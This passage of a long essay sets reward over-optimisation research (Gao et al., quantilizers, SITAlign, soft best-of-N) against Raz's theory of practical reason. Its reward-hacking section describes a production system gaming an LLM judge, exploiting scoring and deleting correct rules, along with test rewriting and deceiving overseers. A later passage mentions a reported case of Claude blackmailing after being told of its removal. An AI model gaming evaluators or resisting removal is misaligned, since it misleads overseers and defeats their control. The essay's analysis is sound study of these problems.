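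The researchers also built most of the exploits themselves, so they knew where to find them. Metoyer could penalise the reset because it was one of seven actions, and Opryshko and colleagues could remove the bonus cell before the first round of training. A capable agent with thousands of possible actions might find a way to reset its reward that its designers had never noticed and so had no reason to penalise.

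## Language models in experiments and in use

A language model can produce too many different answers to list, so researchers can't calculate its best policy in advance, as they can for a small grid world. They can still measure how the quality of its answers changes as they optimise harder, if they have a stand-in for true quality. Most use a large reward model as the stand-in and optimise against a smaller one trained on its labels.

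### True quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the design for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs with it. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

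The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score is

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling, and
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α reflects how quickly quality improves at the start, and β how strongly further optimisation pulls it down. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N sampling:

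| Draws (N) | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 0 |

With these numbers, a developer who stops at ten draws gets 72 per cent of the largest possible gain, so stopping too early loses little of that gain, and so does going moderately past the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-N using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

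Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about larger models, though the comparison covers only two sizes.

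The usual KL penalty raised the language model's proxy score at a given divergence but not its gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, a developer who uses the penalty still has to find out where to stop.

They also considered why the gold score falls. Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would only slow the improvement, so the fall needs another explanation. For instance, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer ones tend to be better, and keep rewarding length after it stops being useful.

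Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning and best-of-N curves both fitted the results well, and about equally so. The data therefore support a rise and fall in performance more clearly than either formula. Correcting for the length of answers did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

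### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each question makes a fraction p of the answers relevant. If a policy learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL divergence of K, its average gain in true reward is at most

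σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the policy has no information about any others. Even with perfect information about those answers, it could do no better than pick the best relevant one. If every answer is relevant and K is unlimited, the gain is at most 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Five hundred times as much data therefore raises the limit by little more than a third.

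Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow as the logarithm of pM. For best-of-N sampling, this means that ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly ten times as many draws.

But their theory doesn't explain why quality falls. To show that a policy can come close to the ceiling, they use a proxy that scores each answer by its expected true reward, given the comparisons. Optimising such a proxy harder eventually stops helping, but on average it never does harm. A shortage of data can therefore cause a plateau by itself, but a fall requires a proxy that makes poor use of the data.

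To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new questions with 8,192 answers each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any number of draws.

The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M. For the smallest proxy, this theoretical formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for the square root of M and 57.1 per cent for M itself. But the plain logarithm of M explained 99.0 per cent, and did slightly better than the theoretical formula when the labels were noisy. With noiseless labels, the theoretical formula had a clearer advantage for the two larger proxies. The experiment is good evidence that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns, but weaker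 evidence for the exact formula.

The experiment by Aouad and colleagues tests the height of the peak more directly than it tests the advice about where to stop, because they found each peak by looking at gold scores, which a developer with only a proxy does not have. They used no human judges and, instead of training the language model by reinforcement learning, approximated the results of such training by reweighting the model's answers.

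### Tuning the strength of selection

A developer who can obtain some true scores can use them to decide how hard to select. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* illustrates the problem with a made-up measure of quality. It rises with an answer's proxy score until about the 92nd percentile and then drops to zero at the very top. On a scale where the best answer is worth 1, best-of-N sampling gives these averages:

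| Draws (N) | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

With 12 draws, the winning answer is usually good, but with 1,000 it almost always comes from the extreme top of the proxy's scores, where the proxy is most misleading. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, average quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. If the turning point is a peak, a developer can find it by checking whether slightly stronger selection would raise or lower quality.

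Another way to limit selection is soft best-of-N, which draws N answers and picks one at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. A parameter λ controls how strongly the scores affect the choice. When λ is zero, every draw is equally likely to be picked, so the method behaves like the original model. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-N. Raising λ helps as long as proxy score and quality are positively correlated among the answers the method tends to choose. The best λ is the one at which that correlation falls to zero.

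The paper first tests this on 60,000 summaries that a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote of a single Reddit post. The researchers reversed the proxy's ranking of its top answers. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, tuned soft selection did about 10 per cent better than ordinary best-of-N once there were about 50 draws or more. Since they built the error into the proxy, the result shows that the method can correct a known kind of fault, but not how common such faults are.

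A second test used proxies with 44 million parameters, trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons from a larger reward model. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong. The researchers scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 questions. Tuning λ found the peak in cases where quality rose and then fell. If the proxy disagreed with the larger model throughout, the best λ was zero, which means ignoring the proxy.

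Some of this advantage is built into the comparison. Soft selection includes ordinary best-of-N as a limiting case, so the best λ can hardly do worse on the scores used to choose it. The guarantee of a single turning point doesn't cover soft selection, and the paper reports that tuning it was harder. More importantly, a developer needs true scores for a sample of answers to choose λ. A care home could ask residents to rate some of its assistant's plans, but the best setting might change once the assistant started planning different kinds of day.

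### Maximising one criterion and holding others at a threshold

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to several criteria. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one criterion, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set levels. Like an agent that uses thresholded lexicographic ordering, it still maximises one criterion, so it is not a satisficer.

As the model writes, the method samples ten possible next tokens (words or parts of words) at each step and estimates how an answer that continued with each one would score on every criterion. It then makes tokens with a high weighted total more likely, subject to a KL penalty. The developer sets thresholds, and the program recalculates the weights for each token. A criterion's weight is zero if its score is comfortably above its threshold, and rises if the score is too low.

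These thresholds apply to expected scores, so the average can meet a threshold even when individual cases don't, as with the coin toss between plans X and Y. A language model could be harmless enough on average and still give some harmful answers.

To show that a threshold can be enough, the researchers scored a model's answers with a harmlessness reward model and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. The scores ran from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged more than 90 per cent of the answers that scored −12 or above to be harmless. This supports the claim that raising the score further often gains little, but nearly one in ten answers above the threshold might still be harmful, and whether that is acceptable depends on the harm.

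The main experiments compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted sum.

| Language model | Criterion to maximise | Criterion with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model. The threshold required answers to be at least as good as the baseline's half the time, a low standard for harmlessness. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness was 22.3 per cent higher than the weighted sum's on the first task and about 10 per cent higher on the second.

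However, the weighted sum did better on the criteria with thresholds. A simpler explanation is that the two methods balanced the same goods differently, and a weighted sum with more weight on helpfulness might have closed the gap. As expected, raising SITAlign's threshold made answers somewhat more harmless and less helpful, but the gain in harmlessness then levelled off.

The experiments don't test whether thresholds reduce over-optimisation, which *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves for later work. Thresholds alone may not reduce it, because the method still maximises a proxy for helpfulness, and an answer that exploits an error in the harmlessness model can meet the threshold as easily as a harmless one. The experiments also use GPT-4 both to justify the threshold and to judge the results, so any errors common to both steps go undetected.

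### Limits on weights, selection and prompts

Developers can optimise a language model by changing its weights, selecting among its answers or rewriting the instructions in its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares how reward hacking arises in each case. The paper includes an exact calculation for an imaginary system with five possible outputs, but no new experiments on language models.

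| Output | Usual frequency | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without optimisation, the average true value is 0.31. Proxy A overrates two rare outputs. As the number of draws grows, best-of-N sampling under proxy A first raises the average to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 because it selects output e almost every time. A stand-in for prompt changes ends at 0.60, with a fixed limit on how far the changes can shift the output. The limit works well here because it keeps the system from concentrating on e.

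Proxy B overrates an output that is already common, and the same limit doesn't help. True value falls to 0.04 with the largest change the limit allows. Best-of-N lowers average true value to 0.18 with just two draws. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would do even worse, because the top half of the distribution consists entirely of output a, which is worth nothing. Staying close to ordinary behaviour protects against errors in how the proxy scores unusual outputs, but a developer also has to check that it scores ordinary ones correctly.

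Limiting the size of a prompt does not limit a model's behaviour, because one added line can change most of its answers while a long addition may change hardly any. Small edits can also add up over many rounds. Wahi therefore recommends measuring how behaviour changes on a separate set of tasks as well as counting edits.

Combining methods can weaken a limit that applies to only one of them. Suppose that a new prompt raises the chance of a disastrous answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, and that the proxy ranks this answer first. Best-of-100 sampling would then return it 63 per cent of the time. This is within the bound, since selection has made the answer at most a hundred times as likely as it was under the new prompt, but the answer is more than 6,000 times as likely as it was in the original system. If the developer then trains the model on the selected answers, the fault may persist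 even without the prompt.

### Reward hacking in working systems

Some of Wahi's examples come from a production system that revises its own prompts to score better with a language model acting as judge. One revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent without making the system more precise at identifying defects. On 47 contract-analysis cases, a run that exploited the scoring passed all of them, while a clean run passed 32 (68.1 per cent). In another incident, corrupted reference labels led the system to delete correct compliance rules.

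A cap on the score did not prevent these failures, since a pass rate already can't exceed 100 per cent. If the developer had told the system to stop revising its prompt once the judge accepted 75 per cent of its explanations, the original prompt would have fallen short and the one that copied the judge's vocabulary would have passed. For the contract cases, a pass mark of 60 per cent might have worked better, since a clean run could meet it. A system that stopped there would have had no need to look for an exploit, though it might still have found the exploit first.

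The corrupted labels are a different problem, because a system that trusts wrong labels can go wrong even if it optimises only mildly. A limit on each round of edits might only have delayed the deletion of the rules, but correcting the labels would have addressed the cause.

To find out whether a bound would have helped, researchers would have to run the same system on the same tasks with and without the bound and check the results against an independent standard. Incident reports don't provide this comparison. They also tend to describe cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often an unbounded system behaves well or a bounded one fails. Wahi likewise notes that the production cases were not a controlled comparison of optimisation methods.

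The type of exploit also matters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts exploits by what the system takes advantage of.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface features | Writing longer or more flattering answers |
| Reasoning | Inventing a justification for a guessed answer |
| The evaluator | Exploiting the blind spots of a judge |
| The environment | Rewriting the tests that check the work |

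A moderate limit on optimisation may prevent failures such as overlong answers, which often develop gradually. It is less likely to stop a model from rewriting a program's tests, because one such change can take the program from failing to a perfect score, which satisfies any pass mark. A quantilizer might avoid the change if programmers in its base distribution almost never rewrite tests to make them pass, but a cap or threshold on the score does not discourage it.

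Wang and colleagues regard reward hacking as a natural result of reducing complicated human aims to simple scores and optimising them hard. They also argue that a model that learns harmless-looking shortcuts may later deceive its overseers in other tasks. If so, bounding one score might not contain the harm. But simplifying an aim doesn't always make its measure exploitable. Wahi points out that a proxy equal to true value plus a constant scores every answer wrongly but still ranks them correctly, so best-of-N sampling can optimise it without doing harm.

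Restricting what a system can do is sometimes more direct than limiting how hard it optimises. A program that can't read the stored answers to a test can't copy them, however strongly its objective rewards a high mark. Wahi's production system also includes test cases with deliberately wrong reference answers. A system that works honestly should fail these cases, so if it passes one, people check whether it has gained access to the answers. These cases may miss an exploit or raise a false alarm, but they give the developer evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's score.

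## Whether Raz's arguments apply to agents that optimise a reward

Raz wrote about people, who can recognise reasons and decide what to do about them, so applying his arguments to artificial agents requires steps he did not supply. Several philosophers and AI researchers have supplied some of these steps, often starting from Chang's work instead of his. Steps in this section with no named author are extrapolations from Raz's view.

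*AI Agents and Hard Choices* objects to judging machines by any theory of practical reason. A driver who refuses to take a 50 per cent risk of killing a pedestrian to arrive a little earlier is responding to a reason. According to the paper, a driving program that always makes the same choice has only ranked one option above the other, because responding to a reason takes intentionality (having thoughts that are about something), which no known AI has. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, want designers to aim for machines that do respond to reasons, including reasons about which ends to adopt, though they accept that machines may never have the freedom that Kantian autonomy requires.

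Much of what Raz concluded doesn't depend on who is right about this. The care-home resident has reasons to want company and rest, and the people who design her assistant have reasons to build it one way rather than another. If nobody has to maximise these goods, designers make no mistake by building an assistant that doesn't maximise them, but a further argument is needed to show that they shouldn't build one that does.

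### Rewards that level off

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, questions whether designers can solve the technical problem of alignment first and then add any values they like. He thinks it will probably be easier to align a reinforcement-learning agent with moral theories that also maximise something over time, such as utilitarianism. Satisficing is one of the alternatives that fit reinforcement learning less obviously. For example, we might want an AI system to treat people with enough respect, but not so much deference that other values suffer.

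Satisficing isn't needed to handle that example. If too much deference reduces honesty, an agent that maximised a correct total of both would avoid excessive deference too. Raz's satiable principles make a clearer case, because a thirty-first bed for thirty residents is pointless even if it costs nothing.

Raz was describing what reasons require of people, and such a principle requires nothing more once it is fulfilled. The obvious way to copy it is a reward that stops rising once everyone has a bed, but an agent that maximises expected reward can always gain by becoming more certain that the beds are there. A member of staff might check them once and then move on, because her other reasons soon outweigh another check. The agent can weigh another check only against the considerations that its designers put into the reward.

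The reward is also hard to write. If the assistant gets a point for every resident with a bed, it can earn more by admitting more residents, without limit. If its reward is the share of residents who have beds, it can reach the maximum by discharging anyone who lacks one. Raz's principle supports neither policy. It concerns what each resident should have, so discharging a resident doesn't meet her claim. Designers could count only those who lived in the home when the assistant started work, but that would leave out anyone who arrived later.

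Developers often learn a reward from people's comparisons instead of writing one. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises this practice for substituting preferences for values. A comparison records which of two plans a rater liked better, but not whether the worse one was good enough. If raters split evenly between plans that are both good enough, the learned reward will level off as it should, but they may also split evenly between plans they cannot rank.

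### What a learned reward does with unranked options

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual model of data on people's choices, which assumes that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility (multiplied by a constant, here 1). Under this model, people choosing between two options of equal utility would pick each half the time, and a larger gap in utility would produce a larger majority for the option with higher utility.

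Suppose raters compare the legal and musical careers, with an equal number of comparisons for each pair. Nearly everyone prefers £71,000 to £70,000 for the same legal work, but they split evenly between music and law at either salary. No single set of utilities fits these results. The best-fitting set puts music halfway between the two legal careers and makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Raters choosing the first | Model's prediction |
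|---|---|---|
| Law at £71,000 or law at £70,000 | 95% | 79% |
| Law at £71,000 or music | 50% | 66% |
| Music or law at £70,000 | 50% | 66% |

An agent that maximises the fitted utility will always choose law at £71,000 over music, though the raters showed no such preference. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model cannot represent their judgements.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* suggests using several reward models with slightly different weights, and treating a choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. With the earlier example's weights for company, 0.45 and 0.55, the models rank plans X and Y differently. They would still do so if Y had 9 points of rest instead of 10, so a small change doesn't settle which plan is better, just as in Raz's test. With 8 points, both models would rank X higher.

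This gives the assistant an incomplete ranking, but somebody still has to choose the range of weights. *The Specification Trap* (2025) follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin in arguing that plural values have no correct weights. That is compatible with the proposal, which needs only a range of permissible weights, but the edges of the range may be as hard to defend as a single weight.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, draws a stronger conclusion. He uses Chang's account of parity to reject the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward, and concludes that AI cannot, and should not, resolve hard choices. His main example is a hiring program that has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness for such programs, and several plausible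 conditions can't all hold at once except in special cases. Goodman infers that the definitions are on a par.

The conflict between the conditions doesn't establish that the definitions are on a par. Two options can each be better in some respect even though one is clearly better overall, so a particular employer might have good reason to prefer one definition. If some definitions are on a par, Goodman thinks only people can choose between them, by committing to one and so creating a reason for it.

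A machine has to do less to choose rationally between undefeated options on Raz's view than on Chang's. Goodman reports that Chang counts Raz among the sources of a "passivist" view, on which rational agents recognise reasons and respond to them but don't create any. On Raz's account, a person who faces two undefeated careers doesn't have to create a reason before choosing. An artificial agent that picks either career hasn't gone against the balance of reasons, but it hasn't exercised a will in Raz's sense, and it won't live with the result. A woman who chooses music acquires pupils, colleagues and ambitions that give her further reasons, and she is the one who has to care about them even if an assistant chose for her.

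### Tossing a coin, following a default or asking

An assistant that finds two undefeated plans can pick one at random. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that a coin toss is always intrinsically permissible when options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but never when they are on a par. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* rejects that ban for small matters, such as a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona. It treats Sartre's student differently, because tossing a coin seems a poor way to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother. Judged only by the strength of the reasons, Raz's view appears to permit a coin toss in both cases, though it might still be a bad way for the student to run his life.

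Choosing at random can also leave an agent worse off. In the money pump, an agent swaps law at £71,000 for music and then music for law at £70,000. An assistant that tossed a coin at each offer would make both swaps a quarter of the time, whereas one that kept what it had by default would make neither.

A default can also record a decision that people made in advance. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* describes how researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers in the United States. Offering organs over longer distances reduces regional inequality but adds transport time and risk. The researchers discarded any rule that did worse than another on every count that mattered and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. Once they choose, a computer can rank the patients for each liver without asking anyone. This seems a good model for frequent decisions, provided that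 someone with the authority to decide has done so. By contrast, engineers mostly tune the weights in driving software until the car performs reliably, and nobody claims that those weights reflect a considered view about how to share out risk.

The third possibility is for the agent to ask a human. In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, Chang proposes that designers build AI systems to recognise when options are on a par and leave those choices to human commitment. She admits that this could be inefficient. It would be dangerous in a moving car, and *AI Agents and Hard Choices* makes the same point about automated trading and military systems. Asking is better suited to infrequent choices that allow time to think. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that whether to delegate depends on the structure of the choice and the values involved, not on how much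 is at stake.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a different reason for wanting machines to ask. As Wright and Sparks explain, he wants them to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. Suppose the care-home assistant is 70 per cent sure which day the resident would choose, and that she loses 2 points if it guesses wrong and 0.5 if it interrupts her to ask. Guessing would lose her 0.6 points on average, so the assistant asks. Once it is 80 per cent sure, guessing would lose her only 0.4, so it stops asking.

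Goodman objects to Russell's approach on the grounds that what people value depends partly on reasons they create when they choose, which their earlier behaviour can't reveal. Raz would not put it that way, but on his view too there may be no correct answer for the assistant to discover. The resident's reply settles the matter because it is her day. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep asking about things she cares about, even when it could predict her answer. This reason is weak when the choice is between two kinds of biscuit, or when questions tire her. A sensible assistant might ask her each month how sociable she wants her weeks to be, then use her answer as a default.

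Handing over hard choices would prevent only some kinds of misalignment. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, illustrates the alignment problem with the example of Anthropic's model Claude resorting to blackmail after being told of its removal. Blackmail isn't on a par with leaving people alone, so even a machine that recognised parity perfectly would have no hard choice to hand over in that case.

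An agent might also settle a hard choice by changing its own objectives, as people do when they reconsider their priorities. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* reports that no known technology lets AI agents do this the way people do, and warns that the ability could make them harder to interpret and more likely to pursue goals that conflict with ours. Raz's arguments give designers no reason to take that risk, because they don't imply that every choice must have a best option.

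### Respect as a limit on action

The assistant that discharges a resident to improve its bed score fails to respect her. For Raz, respect consists largely of not doing certain things, so it translates naturally into a constraint on the agent's actions that holds however much the agent would gain by breaking it. Some moral theories similarly treat rights as limits on the pursuit of good results, and Gabriel thinks it may be difficult to guarantee that an agent guided mainly by optimisation will respect those rights.

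A penalty doesn't work like a constraint. If the assistant loses a point each time it locks a resident in her room, it will still lock one door today to avoid locking two tomorrow. Removing the action prevents this, but also stops the assistant from locking a door when an intruder is in the corridor.

Designers can instead let the agent maximise its reward subject to a limit on constraint violations. Gabriel notes that this approach, perhaps the most promising, requires designers to specify the constraints fully in advance, and that agents tend to satisfy them only approximately. If the limit is one wrongful lock-in per thousand resident-days, a home with thirty residents could have about eleven a year.

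Even a perfect constraint captures only part of what Raz meant by respect, which also involves recognising something's value in thought. Blocking an action involves no such recognition. For a scheduling assistant that may not matter much, since the resident mainly needs her door open. Engagement is harder to capture. An agent that only increases the hours of music in a building could leave a radio playing in an empty room. The assistant has to leave the resident free to listen to a string quartet, join in or walk out, and a count of hours doesn't measure that freedom. It doesn't have to enjoy the music itself.

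### A reward over whole histories

A defender of maximising can reply that a rich enough reward would capture all of this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly agree. For instance, a utility function over whole histories can express the value of keeping a promise, which a Markov reward can't do without careful records.

Such a function can even encode Raz's rule, by scoring a history 1 if the agent never broke a constraint and never chose an option when it knew of a better one, and 0 otherwise. Because a history can record which options were available, the agent may take law at £70,000 when the only alternative is music, but not when the firm also offers £71,000. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions leave no room for incomplete preferences. This function ranks every history, but it doesn't rank law against music, so their objection doesn't apply to the agent's behaviour.

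However, the construction works for any behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that even an agent that does nothing counts as maximising some utility function. We can therefore predict almost nothing about an agent's behaviour from knowing only that it maximises a function over histories. The designer must also already understand Raz's rule to write the function for it.

If the function scores the world instead of the agent's own conduct, for instance by giving 1 if the resident's day really was as good as any alternative, it has more content. But the agent can then always gain by checking a little more, so the certainty problem returns.

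It is also hard to learn such a function from what people do. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may like apples more, but a function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits the evidence equally well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some utility functions would take far too much computation to maximise. The reply that appeals to richer rewards is mathematically sound, but it therefore helps a designer very little.

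### What the trained agent pursues

A planning program that calculates the expected reward of each action pursues the reward its designers wrote. A trained agent may not, because a reward signal can shape its behaviour without becoming its goal. Gabriel quotes a standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which the agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that researchers use "reward" for several different things, including what is desirable in itself, a signal that promotes learning, and a goal.

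Suppose designers stop rewarding company after four hours a day, but visitors never stay longer than four hours during training. An agent that seeks four hours of company and an agent that seeks as much as possible then earn the same reward, so training gives no reason to favour the first. When the home extends its visiting hours to ten, the second agent may fill the whole day. Conversely, an agent trained on an uncapped reward might learn to arrange two visits and stop, because a third visitor never came. Metoyer's grid-world agents also fell well short of the reward available to them.

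Even if Raz is right about company, a reward that levels off doesn't guarantee that an agent will stop when it has enough, and an agent may stop without such a reward. To find out whether an agent will stop, designers would have to test it in situations where its possible goals would lead to different behaviour, for instance by offering it eight hours of visitors.

*AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that a language model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting text rather than choosing between them, and that its developers settled the trade-offs among their own objectives during training. A model may well describe the choice as hard and explain why, but that is weak evidence that it has an incomplete ranking of its own. Researchers who treat language models as decision-makers can study their choices, but choices alone can't show whether the options are tied or incommensurable.

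### Tools that maximise within limits

Designers may not want an artificial agent to resemble Raz's chooser. A route planner that finds the quickest way to the concert hall maximises one thing, and the passenger decides whether to go. Raz's arguments don't count against such a design. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that people are typically willing to trade off their values within a limited context, even if they would not do so in general. They describe most current AI systems as tools of this kind, with a bounded task and no objectives concerning what happens afterwards.

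The reply is weaker for an assistant that works across many tasks. If it adds up its rewards from all of them, it gains by steering people towards requests that are easy to satisfy. For example, if it can earn 9 points for reading a story aloud but only 6 for planning a difficult day, it has a reason to persuade the resident to ask for stories.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose giving such an assistant preferences that are complete only within a given sequence of tasks. It would rank ways to plan a day, and separately rank ways to read a story, but it would have no preference about which the resident requests. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale. The incompleteness is meant to limit manipulation, and it would serve that purpose even if stories and well-planned days were perfectly comparable. They also argue that incomplete rankings represent people's values more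 faithfully, and this argument is closer to Raz's.

They would also replace preferences as the target of alignment with norms suited to a system's social role, such as that of a good assistant. This allows for respect, since a good assistant doesn't lock people in. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* replies that the norms of a role can themselves produce hard choices. A good care assistant should encourage the person it cares for to spend time with others and should also protect their rest, but it can't tell from its role which to put first.

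### Why the case for quantilizers is separate

Gabriel mentions quantilizers immediately after satisficing, and suggests that satisficing may be a partial solution to the dangers of strong optimisation. This makes it easy to confuse not maximising because of the nature of the goods with not maximising because the measure is faulty.

Suppose that every extra hour of company is worth as much as the last, without limit. Raz's argument from satiable principles then fails for company, but a quantilizer's limit on expected harm still holds, because the proof doesn't depend on how valuable company is. If the assistant counts minutes in a busy corridor as company, the designer still has just as much reason to limit how hard it pursues that count.

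Suppose instead that the assistant scores every plan correctly. In the earlier example with q = 0.2, the quantilizer picks its top-scoring plan on only 5 per cent of days. On the other 95 per cent, it passes over a plan that it has correctly scored as better. Raz's rule forbids this, so with an accurate measure his view counts against using a quantilizer. With a faulty measure, his view can be compatible with using one, since a higher score may not show that one plan is better than another.
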